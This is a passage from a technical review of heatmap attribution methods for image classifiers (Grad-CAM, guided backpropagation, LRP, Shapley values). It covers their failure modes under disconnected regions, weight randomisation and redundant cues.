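Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps before pooling, and $h' \times w'$ is their size after it. The last factor is the norm of the picture patch beneath the cell, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The bound is positive unless the patch is completely black, and it grows as the patch gets brighter. The bound is the same for the upper and lower halves, so it does not depend on whether the linear layer uses the cell.

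The theorem is weaker than it may look because its expectation is an average over random draws of the weights. Reversing the sign of every weight in the linear layer reverses the sign of the weighted sum at each cell, and Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero. A given cell is therefore blank in about half the draws, and the positive values in the other half make the average positive.

The theorem also covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend these restrictions by citing work in which some networks stay close to their starting weights during training, and by noting that a single layer has been the dominant choice since ResNet. But ResNets average each feature map before the linear layer, so that layer has no separate weights for the lower half that could be set to zero. In the 2025 conference summary of this work, *CAM-Based Methods Can See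 through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau still name the focus on untrained networks as the main limitation.

Their experiment gives stronger evidence, since it uses a trained network. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which leaves final feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. They then fixed all the weights between the lowest nine rows of cells and the first fully connected layer at zero, and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. Each cell responds to a wide patch of the image, so the five rows that are still connected also receive information from further down. The bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the area, lie outside the patches those five rows respond to and cannot influence the output.

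The network remained a reasonable classifier. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut. Its highest-scoring class was correct for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% without the cut.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues needed test pictures with something worth highlighting in the disconnected strip. They made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one picture for each of 100 animal classes. In the first set, the top 170 rows of each picture come from one ImageNet photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same kind of animal, which leaves a visible seam. For the second set, an image generator drew one animal on top of another of its kind, and the researchers cropped each picture so that the lower animal lay mostly in the strip.

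For each heatmap, they divided the norm of the values in the strip by the norm of the whole map. The table shows the average ratios, along with the value for a uniform map, $\sqrt{54/224}$.

| Method | Composite photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
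| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Uniform map | 49.1% | 49.1% |

These are ratios of norms, so they overstate the share of the map's brightness that falls in the strip. A ratio of 22.7% means the strip holds about 5% of the sum of squared values. Grad-CAM did much better than a uniform map on average but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points on the composites. Stretching the coarse grid to the size of the picture cannot explain the highlights, because the connected cells cover only the top 80 rows of pixels and the strip starts 90 rows below those.

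Two of the failing methods, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, don't use gradients, so inaccurate gradients are not the cause either. Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the relative fall in the score as that map's weight. Score-CAM multiplies the image by each feature map and bases the map's weight on the classifier's score for the result. Both run a kind of removal test on whole feature maps, but they apply each map's weight equally to all its cells.

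Eigen-CAM, whose maps had looked the most plausible in the polyp audit, did worst here. It put slightly more of its highlighting in the strip than a uniform map would.

HiResCAM highlighted nothing in the strip, but its maps were blank from row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the picture, and only the bottom 24% has no influence on the classifier. The other 37% is covered by cells that the classifier ignores, but the connected cells higher up also depend on those pixels. So a blank area in a HiResCAM map doesn't prove that the pixels there have no effect.

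The experiment shows that a trained network with respectable accuracy can produce these false highlights, but it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary networks, which don't have a band of weights fixed at zero.

### Disconnected photographs and planted rules

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, ran each separately through the convolutional layers of a VGG-11 or a ResNet-18, and gave each its own copy of the final classifying layers. In this test, called DiFull, the class score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, which exposes methods that highlight anything resembling the class. Each map is scored by the share of its positive attribution that falls in the correct quarter, so a uniform map scores 0.25.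 The researchers computed 2,000 maps per method, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 0.99 confidence.

Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the class because it averages the gradient over the whole grid, even though the gradient is zero in three quarters of it. The usual exemption for ResNets doesn't apply here, because each class score now pools only one quarter of the cells. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, avoided the error. The plain gradient was almost perfect, since it is exactly zero in a disconnected photograph. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the score.

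RISE did poorly even though it works by masking the input. Each of its 1,000 random masks covers parts of all four photographs, so RISE gives a pixel in the wrong photograph some of the credit for what the same mask leaves visible in the right one.

In an earlier version of the grid test, the network processed all four photographs together, which made failures hard to interpret. If a map for one breed of dog also marked a dog of another breed, the network might have used both. DiFull removes this ambiguity, but as Rao and colleagues note, it cannot be used to assess where the attribution falls within the correct photograph.

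Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, left the network's connections intact and controlled the rule it learned. Each picture was 64 × 64 pixels and had up to three white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. They trained networks on seven rules. Under one simple rule, the label was 1 if the large box was present, whatever else the picture contained. One complex rule required both boxes. Under another, the label depended on the large box if the small box was present, and on the letter if it wasn't.

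A map counted as successful if more than half of its total attribution fell on the objects that mattered under the rule. For the simple rules, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, a smoothed version of it, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects drew attribution away from the relevant ones, although the rule had not changed.

The methods did much worse on the complex rules. Only one method succeeded on every type of picture, and only for one of the five rules. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, was among the best overall, but it highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user who didn't already know the rule could not have worked it out from these maps. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's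 worst results fell far below the threshold, even for the simple rules.

This is weaker evidence of irrelevance than a cut connection. The networks labeled new pictures nearly perfectly, so the irrelevant objects rarely changed the decision, but an irrelevant letter could still shift the logit slightly without changing the label. The measure also penalizes methods for attribution on the empty background. That may help explain why the plain gradient, which is noisy, did badly here but almost perfectly on DiFull, which only checks for attribution in the wrong photograph.

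### Methods that change the backward pass

Guided backpropagation also scored almost perfectly on DiFull, but it is one of the least trustworthy methods because, like others in its family, it alters the gradient calculation to get cleaner maps.

A computer calculates a gradient by working backwards from the logit, one layer at a time, and passes through the ReLU units on the way. Write $y$ for the input that a unit received when the network processed the picture, and $R$ for the gradient that arrives at the unit on the way back. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compare three rules for what the unit passes on:

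$$T_{\text{gradient}} = R\,\mathbb{1}[y>0] \qquad T_{\text{deconvolution}} = R\,\mathbb{1}[R>0] \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = R\,\mathbb{1}[y>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) had already shown that deconvolution is equivalent to the gradient apart from this step. If a unit has $y = 2$ and $R = -3$, the gradient passes on −3, because a stronger response from that unit would lower the class score. The other two rules pass on zero, as they do for negative values at every ReLU layer.

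Deconvolution and guided backpropagation produce maps that look sharp and convincing but hardly depend on the class. Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for the predicted class and several random classes. The noisy gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" depend on different parts of a picture, a map that is the same for both must be wrong for at least one of them.

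Their explanation starts from an untrained network with one layer of random filters followed by one fully connected layer. Let $q$ be a small patch of the picture, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter and $v_i$ the weight that connects this filter's response at this patch to the chosen class. Up to scaling, guided backpropagation draws the patch as

$$\sum_{i\,:\;w_i \cdot q \,>\, 0} \max(0, v_i)\, w_i$$

The sum includes only filters that responded to the patch, and a filter responds only if it points partly in the same direction as the patch. The random filters tend to cancel out in all other directions, leaving a copy of the patch.

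For example, let $q = (1, 0)$, and let the filters (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, −0.8) respond to it. With equal positive weights they add up to (1, 0), the patch itself. The true gradient also allows negative weights, and with weights of 1 and −1 they add up to (0, 1.6), which is perpendicular to the patch. Choosing another class changes the weights, but guided backpropagation keeps only positive ones, so with many filters the sum still points along the patch.

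Nie and colleagues prove that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation on such a network approximately reproduces the input picture for every class, while the true gradient gives random noise. For 3 × 3 pixel filters on a colour picture, they estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most on the order of 1,000 filters.

Deconvolution also produces noise in this simple network, because its backward pass doesn't depend on which filters responded. With max-pooling, the backward pass returns the gradient only to the largest value in each window. That value usually comes from a filter that responded, so deconvolution also begins to reconstruct the image. The reconstruction is imperfect, which may explain the odd textures in its maps.

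Training makes the copy less complete because trained filters match only some of the patterns a patch can contain, and patches that match no filter are left out. The first filters of an image network respond mostly to edges, so the remaining picture tends to look like an outline drawing of the object. Viewers can easily mistake this outline for evidence that the network recognised the object by its shape.

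Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, replaces the gradient with a quantity called relevance. The relevance starts as the value of the logit, and each layer divides it among the units below. Under one version, the $z^+$ rule, unit $i$ receives

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{[w_{ji}h_i]^+}{\sum_k [w_{jk}h_k]^+}\; r_j$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's activation, $w_{ji}$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ sets negative values to zero. Each unit thus gets relevance in proportion to its positive contributions. Two other methods, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, use the same rule.

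Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed why this loses track of the class. Passing relevance through a layer amounts to multiplying it by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches one that turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Suppose each layer applies

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

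and the relevance for "dog" starts as (1, 0) and that for "cat" as (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and anyone comparing the two heatmaps would see no difference. The layers nearest the output have the least influence on the map, although they are the ones that decide between classes.

Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones because each unit connects only to its neighbours, but the convergence is still strong in real networks. Sixt and colleagues used VGG-16 to compute maps of one picture for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", and scaled both to run from 0 to 1. The sum of the absolute differences between the two maps (the L1 norm) was 0.000371.

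One form of LRP does not converge in this way. It keeps the negative contributions and, in networks built from ReLUs, linear layers and max-pooling, gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. A compromise rule that gives negative contributions less weight than positive ones still converged at its most common settings. Settings extreme enough to prevent convergence produced noisy maps. DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input such as a blurred copy, was the only method with a modified backward pass that did not converge. Its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, it converged too.

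### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for such failures in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and computes the heatmap again. A method that explains what the network has learned should give a different map. The tester can randomise all the weights at once, the layers cumulatively from last to first, or only one layer.

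The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a companion test that compares the network with one trained on shuffled labels. It also lists three measures of similarity between maps: the correlation between pixel ranks, the structural similarity index, and the correlation between histograms of edge directions.

Guided backpropagation failed these tests, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Sixt and colleagues later found that most methods with a modified backward pass also fail. In their example, randomising the last layer changed the network's prediction but not guided backpropagation's map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods and found that all those with an unmodified backward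 pass respond to the change of weights.

Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test because randomising the network changes the weight it gives to each feature map, which changes the heatmap. Within any one network, however, it applies that weight to every cell of the map, including cells with no connection to the output. A method can therefore pass the test and still highlight the disconnected strip in the altered VGG-16.

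Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing the test can be misleading too. The original experiments used handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so a good method would highlight the digit in the trained network and might reasonably do so in a random one. Two similar maps would then reflect the task, not a fault in the method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the comparison over several tasks $t$ to which the same picture $x$ could belong:

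$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]$$

where $S$ is the heatmap, $M_t$ the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ the random network.

They then designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for a random one. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some of the digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they paired photographs from two groups, for example an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the photograph from the first group. After they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. It highlighted both in a random network and in one without the fine-tuning. Guided backpropagation therefore passes this test, so the result is no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

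The reply refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network, though its evidence consists of example maps that the reader compares by eye. It doesn't address the objection that the maps are nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues compared classes while keeping the trained network, its task and the picture the same. The two findings are compatible because the later layers have little effect on guided backpropagation's maps, but the earlier layers still shape them, and a network trained to disregard the baboon may already suppress it there.

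### What researchers still use

Grad-CAM remains a standard choice, and the 2026 studies of polyps, breast scans, sign language and deepfakes all used it. The averaging error may not affect their maps, because it disappears at the last convolutional layer of networks such as ResNet. Readers of a Grad-CAM study therefore need to know the architecture and the layer to tell whether the error could affect its maps.

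Modified backward passes are also still in use. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) describes a recent proliferation of them and notes that they have helped to expose networks that rely on spurious correlations. It accepts that several of them give nearly identical maps after randomisation, and proposes reading the maps as showing the input information used in the decision instead of as scores for each part of the input. On that reading, a bright region does not indicate how much removing it would lower a class's score, which is what most users take it to mean. A year later, Sarpong and Commey listed failure of the sanity check as the characteristic problem of modified backward passes, with guided backpropagation as their example.

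The randomisation test has become routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new transformer for image classification, randomising the layers step by step and correlating the maps from before and after. The correlations were low, which the paper takes to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Grad-CAM would also pass this test, so the result shows that the maps depend on the model's weights, but not that removing a highlighted region would change the output.

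## Regions the classifier uses but whose removal changes nothing

A correct heatmap can fail a removal test if the picture contains more evidence than the classifier needs, as in the "or" model $f_3$. The simplest case is a score equal to the larger of two cues,

$$s(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

where a cue counts as 1 when present and 0 when removed. With both cues in the picture, removing either leaves the score at 1, but removing both takes it to 0. Each cue is a no-effect highlight on its own, yet a heatmap that left both of them dark would be wrong, since nothing else in the picture supports the class.

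Shapley values, which average a part's marginal gain over all the sets it could join, give both cues credit. Cue 1 raises the score by 1 if it joins before cue 2, and by 0 if it joins afterwards:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.5$$

Cue 2 also gets 0.5. But both cues also get 0.5 in a classifier that needs them together, where the score is the smaller of the two cue values. Cue 1 then adds 0 to the score when it joins first and 1 when it joins second. Both cues get 0.5 as well if the score is the average of the two values.

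| Score | Drop after removing one cue | Drop after removing both | Score with one cue kept | Shapley value of each cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

When two regions are equally bright in an exact Shapley heatmap, a reader can't tell whether covering one of them will reduce the classifier's score to zero, halve it or leave it unchanged.

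In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues object to deletion tests because whichever of two such cues the tester removes first looks useless. As with $f_3$, a flat start to the deletion curve isn't evidence against the heatmap here.

Some tests try to solve this problem by deleting the highlighted features from the whole dataset, training a new network and checking whether its accuracy falls. This doesn't work, as Zhou and colleagues point out, because the original network may have used only $x_1$, while the new one reaches the same accuracy with $x_2$. The test would then reject a correct attribution to $x_1$. The redundancy is in the data, not in the original network, so removing $x_1$ from an input would still lower the original network's score.

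Gradients can also miss redundant evidence. The function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ equals $\max(x_1, x_2)$ when each cue is 0 or 1. At $(1,1)$, a small change in either cue leaves the sum above 1, so the gradient is zero for both. A gradient map and a single removal would both miss the cues, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a region is unused.

### Confidence close to 1

Even when no cue is redundant, the softmax function can hide a region's effect, as it did in the earlier example when the dog logit fell from 12 to 9. With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin $m$, which is the predicted class's logit minus the other logit:

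$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Suppose the margin is 10 and four regions each contribute 3 to it. The table shows the effect of removing them one after another.

| Regions removed | Margin | Confidence | Fall at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.99995 | – |
| 1 | 7 | 0.99909 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98201 | 0.0171 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73106 | 0.2510 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.11920 | 0.6119 |

The regions contribute equally, but whatever the order of removal, the last one removed lowers confidence about 700 times as much as the first. With a tolerance of 0.01, each region counts as a no-effect highlight when removed alone. This happens because the confidence $p$ saturates. Its slope with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25 and only about 0.00005 at a margin of 10.

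Measuring the margin instead of the confidence avoids this problem, since each removal lowers the margin by 3. But a network can also saturate before the softmax, as $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ does, and then the logits don't change either. If a removal lowers the margin but not the confidence, the region has an effect, but the softmax is saturated. If neither changes, the region may be redundant or unused.

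### Shapley values and logical relevance

Shapley values do better than single removals when two cues are redundant. But Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Shapley values can assign importance to features that no minimal explanation of the prediction includes.

An abductive explanation is a set of features that, when fixed at their values in the input, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. The set must also be irreducible, meaning that dropping any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if at least one such set includes it, and irrelevant otherwise. If the score is the larger of two cue values and both cues are present, either cue alone guarantees the result, so both are relevant.

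One of their examples is a classifier with three features that can each be 0 or 1:

$$\kappa(x) = (x_1 \land x_2) \lor (\lnot x_1 \land x_3)$$

Here $x_1$ determines whether the output equals $x_2$ (if $x_1 = 1$) or $x_3$ (if $x_1 = 0$). For the input $(1,0,1)$ the output is 0, and fixing $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ guarantees that output. These two values form the only abductive explanation, so $x_3$ is irrelevant.

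To compute Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva define the value of a set of features as the average output over all inputs that match the explained input on those features. The Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are −0.25, −0.375 and 0.125. The irrelevant $x_3$ gets a positive value because fixing $x_3 = 1$ raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.75 when the switch is not fixed.

The input $(1,1,1)$ produces the reverse error, in which the exact Shapley value misses a redundant feature, $x_1$. The output is 1, and both $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ guarantee it, so all three features are relevant. Their Shapley values are 0, 0.375 and 0.125. Changing $x_1$ alone has no effect, because the switch then selects $x_3$, which is also 1. Changing both $x_1$ and $x_3$ turns the output to 0.

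*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with arbitrary numbers of variables. An invented function with four features shows how:

$$\kappa(x) = x_2 \land (x_1 \oplus x_3) \land \lnot x_4$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that exactly one of the two features is 1. For the input $(0,0,0,0)$, the output is 0. Fixing either $x_2$ alone or both $x_1$ and $x_3$ at 0 guarantees this output, so $x_4$ is irrelevant. The Shapley values of $x_1$ through $x_4$ are −0.031, −0.115, −0.031 and 0.052, so $x_4$ ranks above both $x_1$ and $x_3$ in absolute value.

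A defender of Shapley values can reply that "irrelevant" has a narrow meaning here. The classifier uses $x_4$, since changing it from 0 to 1 in the input $(1,1,0,0)$ turns the output from 1 to 0. Its Shapley value is positive because $x_4 = 0$ keeps an output of 1 possible, so $x_4 = 0$ counts against the actual output of 0. A reader who notices the sign wouldn't conclude that $x_4$ caused that output. This defence is weaker for heatmaps that show only size, or for people who read the ranking as a list of causes, which is the misuse that *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* warns about.

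Representing absent features differently doesn't settle the dispute. If the tester sets them to 0 instead of averaging, the values for the switch example at $(1,0,1)$ become −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The relevant $x_2$ gets 0 because it is already 0 in the input, and the irrelevant $x_3$ gets a value equal in magnitude to that of $x_1$.

The logical definition is also hard to apply to images. An abductive explanation must guarantee the decision for every setting of the remaining pixels, including settings that look like no photograph, so an explanation of a real picture would probably have to include a very large number of pixels. Huang and Marques-Silva propose an alternative score, computed by listing all the explanations, that gives irrelevant features zero, but they accept that it would be difficult to compute for complex models. Their algorithms for exact Shapley values use a complete truth table,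 which doubles in size with each added feature. They also found that SHAP, a widely used tool that approximates Shapley values, almost never ranked features in the same order as the exact calculation, so a surprising SHAP heatmap may reflect the approximation and not the definition of Shapley values.

The two approaches measure different properties of $x_3$ in the switch example. Changing $x_3$ alone leaves the output at 0. Changing $x_1$ alone turns the output to 1, but changing $x_1$ and $x_3$ together leaves it at 0. Highlighting $x_3$ is therefore a mistake if the heatmap is meant to show which inputs guaranteed this prediction, but defensible if it is meant to show which inputs could matter once another input changes.

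### When a cue's influence leaves its location

Removing a cue inside the network sometimes has no effect, even when removing it from the picture has one. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tracked this in a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16).

Wang and Lu mainly used two sets of composite pictures. Waterbirds consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with 95% of each class on the matching background in training. UrbanCars shows city or country cars with a background and a second object, each of which matches the car in 95% of the training pictures. Wang and Lu swapped the background for one of the opposite kind, or removed the second object, and left the bird or car unchanged. They kept only the pairs in which this edit lowered the logit of the predicted class by at least 0.5, which were 51.4% of those that had passed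 their quality checks across the two datasets and networks.

For each remaining case, they ran the network on the original picture $x$ and the edited picture $x'$. They then ran it on $x$ again, replacing the states at the cue's location in one layer with those from the edited run. They did this separately for every layer they tested.

Write $h^+_l(u)$ and $h^-_l(u)$ for the states at location $u$ of layer $l$ in the original and edited runs, and let $M_l(u)$ be 1 at the cue's location and 0 elsewhere. Locality measures how much of the difference between the runs remains at that location:

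$$L_l = \frac{\sum_u M_l(u)\,\lVert h^+_l(u) - h^-_l(u)\rVert}{\sum_u \lVert h^+_l(u) - h^-_l(u)\rVert}$$

Withdrawability measures how much of the cue's effect on the logit the replacement undoes:

$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_{c,l}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x')}$$

where $z_{c,l}$ is the logit after the replacement at layer $l$. Suppose the logit is 6 for the original picture and 4 for the edited one. If replacing the states in an early layer gives 4.2, withdrawability is 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer gives 5.8, it is 0.1.

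Wang and Lu dated the decline of locality to the point where it stayed at or below half its starting value for two tested layers in a row, and lock-in to the point where withdrawability stayed at or below 0.2 for three in a row. In the table, a depth of 0 is the first tested layer and 1 is the last. They also trained a separate module to reconstruct the states without the cue. The final column gives the share of lock-in cases in which the module's best correction came before lock-in.

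| Pictures | Network | Locality fell first | Lock-in occurred | Median depth of lock-in (middle half of cases) | Best correction before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) | 88.2% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) | 91.0% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 (0.57–0.75) | 83.4% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) | 86.7% |

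So the cue's traces usually spread first, and replacing the states at its original location stopped working later. But the thresholds favour this order, because locality only has to halve while withdrawability has to fall to a fifth. If both declined from 1 at the same rate, locality would cross its threshold first. Wang and Lu found almost the same ordering with withdrawability thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3, but they don't report a test with equal thresholds.

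Lock-in can occur even if the original location keeps its information, because the network may hold copies of the cue's effect in several places. Replacing one copy would then change nothing, just as removing one of two redundant cues changes nothing. Replacing the states everywhere except at the cue's location would help distinguish lost information from redundant copies. Part of the decline in the transformer also results from the experimental setup. Wang and Lu never replaced the classification token, so if the final decision depends only on that token, replacing image tokens after the last block cannot affect it.

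The result is surprising for backgrounds because they cover so much of the picture. A cell of the ResNet's grid counts as background if the background fills at least a quarter of it, so the only cells not replaced are those mostly inside the bird or other objects. Lock-in means that these cells are enough to preserve at least 80% of the background's effect on the logit. As a control, Wang and Lu replaced random regions of the same size that didn't overlap the cue, and didn't find the same pattern. Such a region exists only if the cue covers no more than half the grid, so the control cannot include a small bird on a large background. Widening the replaced region delayed lock-in but didn't eliminate it. Choosing new backgrounds regardless of class gave similar lock-in depths, with a rank correlation of 0.79 over 2,312 pairs.

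This matters for heatmaps computed from late layers, such as Grad-CAM's. In a ResNet, each cell of the last feature maps adds its own contribution to the logit, so withdrawability at that layer equals the share of the cue's effect that comes through the cells at the cue's location. If withdrawability is 0.2, 80% of the effect comes through cells elsewhere, and a heatmap could be bright on the bird partly because of the water around it. Wang and Lu note that an attribution map may keep highlighting a cue after its location has stopped controlling the prediction, although they don't test heatmaps.

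Removing any of the studied cues from the input lowered the logit by at least 0.5, although the study's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, could suggest that removal has no effect. Only replacing internal states in later layers had little effect. The study provides no examples of highlighted regions that have no effect, and gives no reason to dismiss a region that fails a removal test on the picture itself. It does show that removing a region's states in a late layer may have no effect even though the network relies on the region.

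### Tests that expose redundancy

Removing two regions together shows whether one was compensating for the other. For regions $A$ and $B$, the interaction is the part of their joint effect that the separate effects don't account for:

$$I(A,B) = \Delta_c(A \cup B) - \Delta_c(A) - \Delta_c(B)$$

The interaction is 1 when the score is the larger of two cues, 0 when it is their average, and −1 when it is the smaller. In the earlier picture with an ear and a muzzle, removing either lowers the score by 0.1 and removing both lowers it by 0.8, so the interaction is 0.6. A positive value suggests redundancy, but saturation can also produce one. In the saturation example, removing two of the four regions gives an interaction of about 0.016 in confidence, even though their contributions to the margin add up. It is therefore better to calculate the interaction from the logits or the margin.

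Testing every pair of regions takes 1,176 joint removals for a 7 × 7 grid and 19,110 for a 14 × 14 grid, and can still miss redundancy among three or more regions. If any one of three cues is enough, removing any two leaves the score unchanged, and every pairwise interaction is zero. A faster first step is to remove all the highlighted regions at once and compare the drop in score with the drop from removing a random area of equal total size. If removing the highlighted regions lowers the score much more, the tester can divide them into smaller groups to find the cues that replace one another. If it doesn't, the classifier may not use these regions, or it may have enough evidence elsewhere.

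In Han and Kim's heart scans, replacing the ventricle and the highlighted cells outside it in the same run would show how many of the 62% of cases with no effect were due to redundancy between the two regions.

Wang and Lu corrected for two learned shortcuts on UrbanCars, the background and a second object. They reported the lowest accuracy among the combinations of car, background and second object. This accuracy rose from 47.7% to 68.1% when their module corrected the background states, to 65.8% when it corrected the object's, and to 78.3% when it corrected both. The separate gains add up to 38.5 percentage points, compared with a joint gain of 30.6. The difference may reflect some overlap between the cues, but the worst combination can change from one correction to another, so the gains need not add up even for independent cues. Correcting one cue also increased the measured dependence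 on the other by 4% to 5%.

The opposite test keeps one cue and removes everything else, as the sufficiency measure in *ERASER* does. If the score stays high with either cue alone, each is sufficient and the two are redundant. A low score is harder to interpret, because removing almost all of the picture may itself lower the score, even if the remaining cue would normally be enough.

Zhou and colleagues used such a check on a dataset of dogs and birds whose backgrounds matched the class perfectly. They found that a network trained on this data could do well with the background alone, the animal alone or both. The dataset's creators had concluded that a correct heatmap should mark only the background, because a network achieved high accuracy on the backgrounds alone. But that accuracy didn't show that highlighting the animal was wrong.

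A tester who controls the training data can prevent this kind of redundancy. Zhou and colleagues randomised the labels of bird photographs, then altered the pictures that had one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. Only the alteration predicted the label, so a network with high accuracy had to rely on it. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. SHAP did best of the five attribution methods tested on these 70. On average, it still placed only 69% of its attribution in the areas where alterations could occur, which made up 40% of the picture. Redundant evidence cannot explain the other 31%, because the rest of the picture contained no information about the label.

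## Why removing a highlighted region can raise confidence

Redundant evidence can keep a classifier's confidence steady when a highlighted region is removed, but it can't explain a rise. Unless the content that replaced the region changed the score, a rise means the region had been lowering the confidence. The heatmap may then be wrong, or it may correctly map something other than the confidence.

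### Scores without a sign

Suppose three parts of a picture, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed, determine the logit for a class:

$$z = 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3x_3$$

With all three present, the logit is 1. The absolute gradients are 2, 2 and 3, so a heatmap of them is brightest at $x_3$, the only part that is evidence against the class. Removing $x_3$ raises the logit from 1 to 4. The map correctly shows that $x_3$ has the largest effect, but a reader who assumes that bright regions support the class will get the direction of that effect wrong.

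Attention weights can be misread in the same way because they are never negative. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model labels the review negative but gives both phrases positive weights.

To measure how often this happens, they removed the word or image region with the largest absolute score from each input. They counted a violation when confidence rose after removing an item with a positive score, or fell after removing one with a negative score. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an item: deleting it, blocking attention to it, or replacing it with a neutral token. The table shows the violation rates for plain attention and for three scores that combine it with the gradient.

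| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | Questions about pictures (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Multiplying by the sign alone doesn't change the size of any score, so on the two text datasets the test should remove the same word as it does for plain attention. The fall from 31% to 16% on Yelp then comes entirely from marking some of those words as evidence against the prediction. But the absolute gradient, which adds no sign, lowers the rate just as much, probably because it selects words with a large effect, and the strongest evidence in an input usually favours the predicted class.

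The test counts any rise in confidence as a failure, however small, so some of the 28% to 40% of inputs that failed with plain attention may have highlights with no effect. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were about the same for inputs that failed and inputs that passed, so they did not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging over many removed words hides an error in the highest-ranked one.

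### Competition between classes

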